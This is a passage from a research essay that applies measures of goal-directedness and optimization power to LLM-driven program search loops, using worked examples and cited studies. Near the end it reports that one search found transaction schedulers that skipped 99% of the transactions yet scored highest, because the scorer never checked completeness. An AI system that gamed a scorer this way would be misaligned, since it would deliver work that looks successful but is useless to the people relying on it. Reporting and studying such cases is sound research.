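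The choice of prompts also matters because MEG describes behaviour only in the situations that occur. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in the same loop on eight tasks. Some models that did equally well when asked directly for a solution had very different results after 30 generations of search. The rate at which a model improved on the best result so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the quality of its direct answers did. A score for the proposer should therefore come from prompts that the loop builds, including those from late in a run.

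Sorting programs into a few outcomes is a practical way to handle the size of program space. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) reports suitable figures for a loop modelled on AlphaEvolve and used to improve cosmology programs. In a search for a program that reconstructs the early distribution of matter in the universe, 30.4% of proposals scored higher than their parent, compared with 13.4% in a search for a program that predicts the effects of hot gas.

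If the decision is "beat the parent or not", with a coin flip as the baseline, the first proposer scores 0.08 nats and the second 0.30. The less successful proposer scores higher because both beat the parent less than half the time, and MEG ignores whether a proposer does better or worse than the baseline. The signed version would give −0.08 and −0.30, as if both were trying to fail. Neither result makes sense, because the coin-flip baseline treats writing a better program as no harder than failing to write one.

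A more sensible baseline is a random piece of text. If a fraction $f$ of all possible texts would achieve some goal, and the system achieves it with probability $p$, the definition of MEG gives

$$\text{MEG} = p \ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

With $f = 1/2$, this is the formula for the two-edit loop. Nobody knows $f$ for real programs, but invented values can show how the measure behaves. If one text in $10^{100}$ would beat the parent, the two proposers score 69 and 30 nats, which ranks them correctly.

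We can also use this baseline to compare goals. In the first search, 77% of proposals ran without errors. Suppose that one text in $10^{90}$ runs, and that the loop always returns a working program that beats its parent.

| Goal attributed (scores in nats, with invented baselines) | Proposer | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a program that runs | 159 | 207 |
| Produce a program that beats its parent | 69 | 230 |

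The hypothesis that the proposer wants working code predicts its behavior much better than the hypothesis that it wants a higher score, while the opposite holds for the loop. The result for the proposer isn't sensitive to the invented numbers. If one in $10^{90}$ texts works, improvements would have to be rarer than about one in $10^{228}$ to reverse it. The proposer may still have some preference for improvement. A utility function that ranks improved programs above those that only work, and those above failures, would score about 165 nats, slightly more than one that rewards only working code.

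### Measuring a model against its own text

MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. Given a broad enough class of utility functions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions, just as any object can be described as wanting to do whatever it does. It also follows from one of their theorems that if a system can influence a target only through an intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for that variable as for the target, provided that all utility functions of each are allowed. A proposer affects the world only through its text, so under that condition it will always score at least as high for its text as for anything the text brings about.

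An experiment with no scorer shows how misleading this could be. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models edit a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit. The programs were written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid. In 87% of the main experiment's 150 runs, more than 93% of the edits returned to a structure that had already appeared. The median run visited about 10 structures, compared with about 143 for an older method of random editing.

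If the decision is the structure of the next program, a utility function that rewards only the 10 structures in such a run would give the proposer a score of at least $\ln(143/10)$, or 2.7 nats per edit, even though nothing in the set-up rewards any program. The score would also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Runs averaged 140 structures with a prompt for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 with a prompt for "a small mutation".

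### Goals and abilities

A low score can mean that a system lacks ability rather than a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this objection to MEG and similar measures, which they say often equate goal-directedness with task performance. Their alternative compares a system with the best it could do if it made full use of its abilities:

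$$\text{GD} = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{best}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

where $R$ is the reward. A score of 1 means full use of the system's abilities, 0 means random performance and negative scores mean worse than random. They estimate ability from simpler tasks. For example, they test how accurately a model can measure one toy block before asking it to find the tallest blocks and build a tower.

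If the proposer in the two-edit loop is able to write either edit every time, it scores 0.2 when the scorer prefers A and −0.2 when the scorer prefers B. The loop scores 1 with either scorer, because no rule for choosing among the proposer's four drafts can do better. This measure separates the loop from its proposer more clearly than MEG does, but it depends on the estimate of the proposer's ability. If the proposer can write A at most 60% of the time, it also scores 1 when the scorer prefers A.

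### No cheese, a black hole and other counterexamples

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test MEG with altered versions of the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good at obtaining it, and wandering at random looks the same as searching. They argue that the definition is too permissive, because any agent would count as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

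The formula does not have this consequence, because if no behaviour affects the utility, the only policy in the comparison set is the uniform one, and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this but reply that zero is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. They are right, but this matters little if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, since a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

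The case shows that MEG can fail to detect a goal. Suppose a bug makes a loop's scorer give every program the same number. The loop's MEG with respect to the scorer's output drops to zero, although its selection rule is unchanged and would work normally once someone fixed the bug.

In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Its move still affects its path, so Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the theorem about causal influence applies, and they say this depends on how the observer formalizes the situation. But the theorem isn't needed if the utility depends only on whether the mouse reaches the black hole. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the score is again zero under the definition. Their doubt matters more when the utility function is unknown. If the target also includes the side from which the mouse fell in,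 some utility function will reward falling in from the left, and a mouse that always goes left will get the maximum score.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how to distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as wanting cheese from wanting this particular piece. MEG can do so only if the two goals predict different behaviour. Li and colleagues came across such a case. They wanted accurate reconstructions of the early universe, especially at large scales, but at first they scored programs by average accuracy across all scales. The search found programs that gave up much of the large-scale accuracy for small gains elsewhere. These programs scored well but were useless for the science, so only the goal of a high score predicted the results. When Li and colleagues added a penalty for poor large-scale accuracy, the search produced balanced programs.

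## Which parts change their behaviour when the scorer is changed?

When Li and colleagues changed the scorer in their cosmology search, the search produced different results. Kenton and colleagues treat this kind of response as the mark of an agent, which they define as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe would not adapt in this way, so it isn't an agent.

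To calculate MEG, an observer first has to choose which variable is the decision. Kenton and colleagues instead describe experiments that identify any decisions and goals. Nobody appears to have run these experiments on a program search loop, but the two-edit loop is simple enough to work out the results by hand.

### Causal graphs and mechanism variables

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so its final position ($X$) is the side it chose with probability 0.75 and the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's utility ($U$) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

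A *causal graph* has a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first directly changes the second. Here the graph is $D \to X \to U$. For each of these variables, Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* that stands for the rule that produces it. The mechanism for position, $\tilde X$, is how slippery the ice is. The mechanism for utility, $\tilde U$, is how likely the cheese is to be on each side, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's policy.

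Mechanisms in nature usually don't respond to one another. Countries differ in altitude, for example, but temperature depends on altitude in the same way in all of them. But if someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that learns of the change will start going left, so the graph gets an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. The graph also gets an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$, because if the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from where it headed, the mouse does better to head away from the cheese.

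The timing of a change affects whether it intervenes on a mechanism or only on an ordinary variable. Suppose the mouse faces the same situation many times and learns only from earlier trials. An experimenter intervenes on a mechanism by moving the cheese in every trial and waiting for the mouse's behaviour to settle. Moving the cheese in just one later trial changes only an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt.

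### How the algorithms find decisions and goals

An arrow between two mechanisms isn't enough to establish a goal. The mouse's policy responds to the ice, but its position matters to it only as a way to reach the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore look for *terminal edges*. An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is terminal if it meets two conditions (the names are not from the paper):

- *Value condition:* $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ when $W$ no longer affects any other variable.
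- *Influence condition:* $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ when $V$ no longer affects any other variable.

The experimenter cuts off a variable's effects by giving each variable that depends on it a new rule that doesn't use it. The new rule has to apply in every trial so that an agent can adapt to it.

The arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's policy meets both conditions. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so there are no effects to cut off and the value condition holds. If the mouse's choice no longer affected its position, it would have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved, so the influence condition holds too. The arrow from the ice fails the value condition, because the mouse would ignore the ice if the mouse's position made no difference to whether it got the cheese.

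The paper's Algorithm 1 builds the graph from experiments. For each pair of variables, it changes the first while holding all the others fixed, and draws an arrow to the second if the second's distribution changes. It then tests each arrow between mechanisms against the two conditions. Algorithm 2 uses the results to find agents. If a terminal edge runs from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$, then $V$ is a decision and $W$ is a utility. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, even indirectly, belong to the same agent. A graph without terminal edges contains no agents.

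### Thermostats, trained policies and actor-critic systems

If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. It doesn't adapt, so on this definition the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

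Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. After training, the policy is frozen and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so the process counts as an agent. They accept that it may seem inconvenient to have to consider how a system was made, but argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

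By this reasoning, AlphaEvolve's job-scheduling function resembles the thermostat, and the loop that wrote it resembles the thermostat's designers. The process that created the frozen proposer, however, doesn't respond to the scorer. The company that trained the language model would have trained it the same way if a later user had chosen a different bin-packing scorer. Including the training process may therefore reveal an agent with some other goal, but not one whose goal is the score.

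The number of agents can also depend on how much detail the graph includes. In an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each possible action and an actor uses those predictions to choose an action. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the actor's goal is for the critic's prediction for its chosen action to be high, and the critic's goal is for its prediction to match the actual reward.

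Suppose an experimenter changes how actions affect the world but holds every other rule fixed, including the critic's. The actor's policy stays the same, because it depends only on the critic's numbers. If the critic can adapt and the actor's policy is fixed instead, the critic's predictions change. The algorithms find two agents with different utilities. In a coarser graph with only the action, state and reward, they find one agent that chooses actions to get reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both graphs accurate.

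They also show how an inaccurate graph could mislead a safety analysis. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out that one could reasonably draw the system with the critic as the only agent. Standard methods applied to that graph would lead an analyst to conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, even though in any practical sense it is.

### A single round of the two-edit loop

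One round of the two-edit loop has three variables: the four drafts, their scores and the returned edit. The drafts affect the scores, and the drafts and scores determine which edit the loop returns. The mechanisms for these variables are, in the same order, the proposer's rule, the scorer and the selection rule.

The table shows what happens with four scorers. Two of them give every edit the same score, so we assume that the loop breaks ties by returning the draft it wrote first.

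| Scorer | Proposer's rule | Selection rule | Loop returns A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scores 1, B scores 0 | Write A 60% of the time | Return the highest score | 97.4% |
| A scores 0, B scores 1 | Write A 60% of the time | Return the highest score | 13.0% |
| Every edit scores 0 | Write A 60% of the time | Return the highest score | 60.0% |
| Every edit scores 1 | Write A 60% of the time | Return the highest score | 60.0% |

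Algorithm 1 changes the scorer and tests whether each other mechanism responds, holding the rest fixed. Neither the proposer's rule nor the selection rule does. The loop returns different edits only because the same selection rule is applied to different scores. Changing the proposer's rule or the selection rule also leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The graph therefore has no arrows between mechanisms, so it has no terminal edges and no agents.

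The algorithms still find no agent if we add the score of the returned edit as a fourth variable. The same file rates the drafts and the returned edit, so replacing the file changes both scoring rules, and Algorithm 1 draws an arrow between them. But the arrow fails the influence condition, because the rule that rates the drafts would change with the file even if the selection rule ignored the drafts' scores.

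Loops with an archive also need a variable for the prompt. Changing the scorer would gradually change the prompts, but the proposer's weights are frozen, so its rule, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible reply to a given prompt, would stay the same. Some newer systems train the proposer's weights on the scores during the search. In those systems the proposer's rule changes with the scorer, and the proposer together with its training can count as an agent even within one round, as other reinforcement-learning processes can.

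### Whole runs of the loop

A coarser graph leaves out the drafts. It contains only the returned edit, $E$, and its score, $U$, with an arrow from $E$ to $U$. The mechanism $\tilde U$ is the scorer. Nothing else in this graph affects $E$, so $\tilde E$ is simply how often the loop returns each edit over many runs. The test then goes as follows:

1. Swap the scorer. The share of runs that return A falls from 97.4% to 13.0%, so there is an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde E$.
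2. Check the value condition. The score affects nothing else in the graph, so there is nothing to cut off and the response remains.
3. Check the influence condition. To stop the returned edit from affecting its score, use a scorer that gives every edit the same number. The loop returns A in 60% of runs whether that number is 0 or 1, so the response disappears.
4. Check the opposite direction. Replacing the loop with a program that always returns A doesn't change the scorer, so there is no arrow from $\tilde E$ to $\tilde U$.

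The arrow from the scorer to the returned edit is terminal, so Algorithm 2 labels the returned edit a decision and its score a utility, and finds one agent.

The same test can separate a goal from a means to it. In a bin-packing search, the returned function affects the number of bins, which affects the score, so the graph has the same shape as the mouse's. If the test problems contained larger items, the search would probably return a different function, so there is an arrow from the packing problems to the returned function. But if the scorer ignored the number of bins, changing the item sizes would no longer change the returned function. That arrow therefore fails the value condition, which makes the number of bins a means and the score the goal. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that, if the loop has a goal, it is a high score rather than fewer bins.

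The test can also show how far the loop's goal extends beyond the scorer. Kenton and colleagues discuss an online content recommender that aims for a high number of *predicted* clicks. If engineers derive the predictions from records of past users, a change in how people react to content will eventually change the predictions, and with them the recommendations. The system then adapts to its effects on people, even though its formal target is a prediction. If the predictions come from a source that doesn't respond to people's reactions, the system won't adapt in this way.

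AlphaEvolve searched for a job-scheduling function using a simulator based on past workloads. The search would adapt to a change in Google's workloads only if engineers rebuilt the simulator from new records. Otherwise, it would keep returning functions suited to the old workloads.

People can also appear in the graph as agents. Suppose a user revises the problem description in the prompt to get a higher score. The user's choice and the returned program would both respond to the scorer, and Algorithm 2 would assign them to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a defect, and give the example of a person and a robot with a shared utility, which the algorithm wrongly merges into one agent. The algorithm would treat a user who wanted something the score didn't measure as a separate agent.

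### None or one

The two-edit loop contains no agent in the detailed graph and one in the coarse graph. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had posted a summary of the paper online, and in the discussion there Kenton wrote that he had no results on the question but expected at least one agent to remain when the level of detail changed, even if the number of agents changed. The actor-critic system fits this expectation, but the two-edit loop is a counterexample. The statement in the paper is more cautious: the level of detail may affect whether the algorithms find any agents.

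The two cases differ because the actor and the critic each adapt, whereas no part of the two-edit loop does. The loop's response comes from applying a fixed comparison to varied drafts. A sufficiently detailed graph of an actor-critic system might also contain no agents, because the system learns through many small updates to stored numbers, and the code that makes each update follows the same rule whatever the reward. Finding no agent in a loop's detailed graph is therefore weak evidence that the loop as a whole has no goal.

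However, the coarse result is also easy to obtain. If the loop writes only one draft, it returns A in 60% of runs with either scorer, and the algorithms find no agent. With two drafts, it returns A in 84% of runs when the scorer prefers A and 36% when the scorer prefers B, and the algorithms classify it as an agent. With ten drafts, the figures are 99.99% and 0.6%, but the classification is the same.

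MacDermott and colleagues, whose paper on MEG shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, criticise the earlier paper's definition for giving only a yes or no. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an earlier essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, had already suggested measuring adaptation by degree, using how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs after a change compared with before, and how many kinds of change it can handle. On the second measure, the swap from A to B lowers the two-edit loop's success rate from 97.4% to 87.0% with four drafts, but only from 99.99% to 99.4% with ten.

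### Complications in real loops

The influence condition can fail if the proposer is shown the scores. FunSearch avoids this problem because its prompt only ranks the two parents, and when every program has the same score, that score cancels out of the formula for choosing parents. AlphaEvolve's prompts can include the scores themselves. A language model given a score of 0 may rewrite the program as if it were broken, but make only small changes if the score is 1,000,000, even if the scorer gives every program that same number.

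In one version of the two-edit loop, the prompt shows the score of a starting program of type A. The proposer writes A 60% of the time if that score is 0 and 70% of the time if it is 1. The loop therefore returns A in 60% of runs with a scorer that gives every edit 0, and in 70% with one that gives every edit 1. It responds to the scorer even when the loop's choice can't affect the score, so Algorithm 1 removes the terminal label and Algorithm 2 finds no agent.

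This is strange because the loop still responds strongly to a real swap, returning A in 99.2% of runs when the scorer prefers A and in 13.0% when the scorer prefers B. Kenton and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that an agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one. A proposer that reacts to meaningless numbers breaks this assumption. An experimenter could show the proposer only the ranking of earlier programs, or compare the sizes of the two responses, though the published algorithm has no threshold for ignoring small responses.

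The proof that the algorithms find the right agents also assumes that every agent responds optimally to each change. The two-edit loop doesn't meet this assumption, because it returns the wrong edit in 13% of runs after the swap, whereas an optimal system free to return any edit would always choose B. Real loops are much further from optimal. Kenton and colleagues say the algorithms can still find decisions under weaker assumptions, but may also label something a decision when it isn't one.

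The algorithms can also miss an agent because the proposer's ability is limited. If the proposer never wrote B, the loop would return A with either scorer, and the algorithms would find no agent even though the selection rule was the same as before. An experimenter should therefore try several new scorers, including some that reward programs the proposer is known to write. A response to any of them would be informative, but a failure to respond to one might only mean that the proposer couldn't write the programs that scorer rewarded.

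The archive creates another problem if the scorer is swapped during a run. Suppose the loop keeps a single champion, as Sander's does, stores its score and replaces it only when a draft scores higher. Under the original scorer, the champion is an A with a stored score of 1. After the swap, a new B also scores 1, which isn't higher, so the loop keeps the A forever and appears as fixed as the rock. If the experimenter rescores the champion, its score drops to 0, and the loop replaces it with a B within one round 87.0% of the time and within two rounds 98.3% of the time.

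Kenton and colleagues' instructions for intervening on a mechanism require the new scorer to apply throughout and behaviour to be measured only after it has settled. The simplest way to do this in a program search loop is to start each run with an empty archive or rescore everything in it. Changing the scorer but keeping the old scores can mislead, because it tests how well the loop copes with a disturbance rather than whether it would adapt to the new scorer if it had the chance.

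### What counts as a mechanism?

All these results depend on which variables someone has chosen to treat as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition of an agent does not specify how to make this choice. In their mouse example, the cheese's position is an ordinary variable that the mouse can see. The causal structure is the same as in a graph that treats the cheese's position as a mechanism. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm nevertheless finds an agent only when the graph has mechanism variables, while MEG gives the same score either way.

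The objection applies to the scorer swap, which two observers can describe differently while predicting the same edits. One can treat the scorer as a mechanism and conclude that the loop changes its policy when the scorer changes. The other can treat the choice of scorer as an ordinary input and conclude that the loop always follows the same policy, which is to return whatever scores highest under the current scorer.

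Changing a scorer's code without changing its label can distinguish some systems that look alike under the simple swap. Consider a device that reads the scorer's label and looks up which edit to return. Both the device and the loop respond to an ordinary swap, in which the label changes along with the code. If the experimenter changes the code but leaves the old label in place, the device returns the wrong edit, while the loop adapts because it runs the code. The causal test can therefore rule out this kind of lookup table, which the comparison of agents and devices could not.

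Ryan Carey, who has worked with some of the paper's authors on causal models of incentives, raised a broader objection in the discussion of the paper. To apply the definition to a physical system, an observer has to know what counts as a policy and which of the policy's causes represent the effects of the system's actions. Carey asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubts that these questions have objectively right answers, and concludes that the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to provide a way to identify them.

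Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the method relies on a division between ordinary variables and mechanisms, but replied that repetition can supply that division. The paper illustrates this with a program that repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on what it chose and received in the first, and therefore on the rule that produced the first reward. Leaving out the first round's events and combining the corresponding mechanisms from both rounds gives a simple graph in which the reward rule affects the policy.

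This works naturally for a loop with an archive, because scores from earlier rounds affect later prompts. The two-edit loop keeps no information between rounds, but it tries four drafts before returning one, and these trials provide the information that comes from earlier rounds in Everitt's example. The division is also easier to make in software than in an animal. The scorer and the selection rule are files that an experimenter can read and replace, which nobody can do with an ant's policy, and the proposer's weights fix its rule.

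Repetition doesn't settle every case. Another critic objects that the paper treats policies as constant within an episode, although a person can change policy in response to a single event. Others who know this will take it into account in their plans. The same difficulty could arise with a proposer that changes its approach halfway through a long conversation. Its weights would be constant, but an observer might reasonably say that its policy had changed.

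Everitt considers the practical difficulties less important than Carey does. He thinks the work is valuable mainly because it clarifies how concepts such as agency, influence and incentives are related, and that it hardly matters whether anyone can run the algorithms on a real system. The definition does clarify a disagreement about program search, by showing how it can be true of the same experiment both that the proposer and the selection rule merely follow fixed rules and that the loop adapts to its scorer.

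### Adapting without being remade

In reply to Carey's question about reflexes, Everitt attributed the decision to evolution, which would have given humans other reflexes in another environment. A thermostat's behaviour likewise comes from a decision by its designers. On this view, almost anything that evolution or an engineer has shaped can inherit agency. Everitt suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves rather than because of the process that made them. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He thought an ant probably doesn't quite qualify. He described his thoughts as half-developed and gave no formal definition.

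On this informal test, the programs that a loop returns are not proper agents. If the bin-packing problems change, a stored packing function stays the same until someone runs the search again. The frozen proposer's rule also stays the same when the scorer changes, although the model may adapt its output if the prompt describes the new scorer.

The loop has a better claim to being an agent. After the scorer is changed, the loop finds programs that suit the new one, and nobody has to rewrite the proposer, the selection rule or the code that builds the prompts. But the scorer is part of the loop, so changing it partly remakes the loop. This is more like giving a person a new goal than moving them to a new environment.

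The bin-packing example allows a fairer test. An experimenter can keep the scoring rule, "fewer bins is better", and change only the sizes of the items in the test problems. The goal stays the same, but each packing function now has different results. If the loop, with its code unchanged, then returned a function suited to the new sizes, it would be adapting to a change in the effects of its actions.

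## How much of the optimization does each part contribute?

The causal test classifies a two-edit loop the same way whether it has two drafts or ten, although with ten it returns the preferred edit far more reliably. *Optimization power* captures that difference by measuring, in bits, how improbable a result that good would be without optimization. An observer can then try to divide a loop's bits among the proposer, the selection rule and the archive.

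### Bits, preferences and baselines

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) sets out the calculation. The observer ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the share that are at least as good as the outcome $x$ that the system reached, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm:

$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}.$$

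A result represents about 10 bits of optimization if one in a thousand possible outcomes is at least as good, and about 20 bits if one in a million is. When some outcomes are more likely than others without optimization, the calculation uses probabilities instead of counts.

How much each part contributes depends on whose preferences the observer uses. The scorer in a program search loop supplies an obvious ranking, but the loop's users may have a different one in mind. Contrived goals are also a problem, because an observer could always rank the actual result first. *Defining optimization*, a summary of open problems in the theory of agents, lists this as a difficulty that a good definition has to resolve.

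The answer also depends on the baseline, meaning the probability of each outcome without optimization. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a commenter compared outputting ten million identical binary digits with outputting ten million digits that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings solve the first task, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, more than for the song, yet a few lines of code can do it. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who could only try random strings and check them. It seems easy because people see the short program at once.

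In program search, the baseline can determine how much of the optimization each part contributes. Suppose that one text in $10^{100}$ is as good as a loop's final program. Compared with random text, the program then represents 332 bits of optimization. Picking the best of a million independent samples, roughly the number FunSearch drew, accounts for about 20 of these bits, and the proposer contributes the other 312 by writing sensible code. Random text is the right baseline for measuring the language model's knowledge. To measure what the loop adds, the right baseline is whatever the proposer writes without seeing earlier results, and the proposer then contributes nothing by definition.

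A large number of bits is also weaker evidence of an optimizer than it seems. Chance would produce a 10-bit result only once in 1,024 tries. But another commenter pointed out that if any optimizer would have reached at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer.

### An example with graded scores

The two-edit loop is too small for this measure. If the baseline is a coin flip, the preferred edit counts as 1 bit and the other as 0, so no system can get more than 1 bit. When the scorer prefers A, the loop averages 0.97 bits, a single proposal averages 0.6, and the coin flip averages 0.5.

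Suppose instead that there are a great many possible programs, all with different scores, and that the baseline picks one at random. The proposer draws evenly from the best sixteenth of them, which contributes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. The loop takes 15 independent drafts and keeps the best. The best of $n$ such drafts has on average $1/(n+1)$ of the proposer's range above it, so the winner is on average a sixteenth of the way down that range, which contributes another 4 bits. The total is 8 bits because on average one program in 256 is at least as good as the winner.

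Selection doesn't deserve all of the second 4 bits. A single random program has on average half of all programs above it, which already counts as 1 bit. Compared with keeping the first draft, keeping the best of 15 adds 3 bits. (These figures take the logarithm of the average share. Averaging the bits themselves gives a total of 8.8, of which selection adds 3.3.)

| Bits relative to a random program | Keep the first draft | Keep the best of 15 |
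|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 1 | 4 |
| Proposer, original scorer | 5 | 8 |
| Proposer writes 15 identical drafts | 5 | 5 |
| Proposer, unrelated new scorer | 1 | 4 |
| Proposer, reversed scorer | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In the top two rows, the proposer contributes 4 bits with or without selection, and selection contributes 3 bits with or without the proposer. The contributions add up because the drafts are independent and the proposer covers its range evenly. If the proposer writes the same program 15 times, selection adds nothing.

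Real proposers can come close to this. In Gurkan and colleagues' editing experiment, the median run of 300 edits visited only about 10 structures. If the score depended only on the structure, and each structure were an independent draw, keeping the best would contribute about 3.5 bits, compared with 8.2 bits for 300 different drafts.

Changing the scorer also changes how much each part contributes. If the new ranking is unrelated to the old one, the proposer's drafts can land anywhere in it, so the proposer contributes nothing instead of 4 bits, while picking the best of 15 drafts still contributes 4. If the new scorer reverses the old ranking, every draft falls in the worst sixteenth, and even the best draft represents less than a tenth of a bit of optimization. Selection's contribution therefore depends on the proposer as well as the selection rule, because selection can only return programs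 that the proposer writes.

### Feedback or repetition

Suppose the loop runs for ten rounds of 15 drafts, with an archive that shows the proposer its best earlier programs. A loop without the archive would also improve after the first round, because it would have 150 drafts to choose from instead of 15. The best of 150 independent drafts gives $4 + \log_2 151 = 11.2$ bits, 3.2 more than the best of 15. The archive contributes to the optimization only if ten rounds with feedback give more than 11.2 bits.

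Feedback could contribute much more. Suppose that after each round the proposer sampled uniformly from all the programs that beat the current best. Each round would cut the share of better programs to a sixteenth of its previous value on average, and ten rounds would reach 44 bits. Almost 33 of those bits would come from the archive. Each doubling of the number of independent drafts adds only about 1 bit, so repetition alone would need about a trillion drafts to match that.

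Feedback can also reduce optimization. If the archive led the proposer to repeat its first 15 programs in every round, the loop would finish with 8 bits of optimization, 3.2 fewer than without an archive.

One objection to Yudkowsky's definition was that it omits the number of trials. To measure each part's contribution, an experimenter has to specify that number and compare methods that use equally many drafts. Nobody can rank all possible programs, but an experimenter can sample the proposer repeatedly from the starting prompt and count how many drafts score at least as well as the loop's result. This measures the loop's optimization, in bits, relative to its own proposer. If none of 1,000 drafts does as well, the figure is probably more than 10 bits, though the experiment can't show how much more.

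### Comparisons on real problems

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* comes close to this comparison. It tests ShinkaEvolve, an open-source loop similar to AlphaEvolve, against two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 on language-model use per method per problem. Independent sampling, which keeps the best of many unrelated drafts, beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied it on two others. The other method shows the model earlier programs that ran successfully, but picks them without regard to score. It beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and tied it on two.

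Feedback clearly helped on some problems and showed no benefit on others. On one inequality, where higher is better, ShinkaEvolve reached 0.8955 and independent sampling reached 0.8739. But on a problem about how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, both simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402. The evidence is limited because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem and mixed a strong model with cheaper ones, while the simple methods used only the strong one.

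The same experiments show how much of the improvement can come from people. On another inequality, where lower is better, all three methods improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. The reformulation improved the bound by roughly twenty times as much as the earlier search had. Expert hints in the prompt also helped on a circle-packing problem, where ShinkaEvolve found the target result in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them.

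Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, studied how best to divide a budget between more runs and longer runs. They tested three loop designs, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, with the same language model on five tasks. Each design ran 40 times on each task for 200 iterations per run, producing 8,000 proposals per design on each task. They used the records to calculate the expected best score for every combination of runs and iterations.

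If the archive had no effect, only the total number of proposals would matter, and four runs of 200 iterations would do as well as 40 runs of 20. Oved and colleagues found that the split did matter, and that the best split varied by design and task. With a tenth of the full budget, on a task about scheduling work for language-model servers, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. On a task about scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve gained nothing after 40 iterations. In such cases, starting a new run is a better use of proposals than continuing with more feedback. Some differences are tiny, however. On the server task, EvoX's expected score rose only from 26.254 with one run to 26.256 with forty, so its best split there may not be meaningful.

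The number of runs also changed which design looked best. On a task about sending data between cloud regions cheaply, EvoX went from last place to first:

| Loop design | Expected score, one run (thousandths) | Expected score, best of 40 runs (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

Optimization power counts how many outcomes a result beats and ignores by how much. Keeping the best of 40 runs instead of a single run therefore adds the same 4.4 bits for each design, measured against that design's own spread of results, even though it raised EvoX's score by 53% and AdaEvolve's by 6%.

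The transaction task shows why the choice of ranking matters. Its scorer rewarded schedules that finish quickly but didn't check whether a program had scheduled every transaction. In two of AdaEvolve's forty runs, the search found programs that scheduled only one in every hundred transactions. The best of these scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled all of them scored 4,386. The program that skipped 99% of the transactions is therefore the most optimized by the scorer's ranking, although anyone who needed the transactions processed would rank it near the bottom.

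Oved and colleagues included independent sampling without evolution only as a reference line, so their study shows that the archive affects results but does not measure how many bits of optimization it adds.

### Rare policies

So far the bits have described results. Yudkowsky suggested that one could also ask how improbable it is for a plan to have such a high expected utility. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has developed a measure of this kind for whole policies. *PreDCA*, a summary of one of Kosoy's proposals, describes the main part, which amounts to

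$$g(\pi \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\left[U(\pi') \geq U(\pi)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's policy, $U$ is a utility function, and $\xi$ is a baseline distribution over policies. The score is high if a policy drawn from $\xi$ would rarely do as well as $\pi$.

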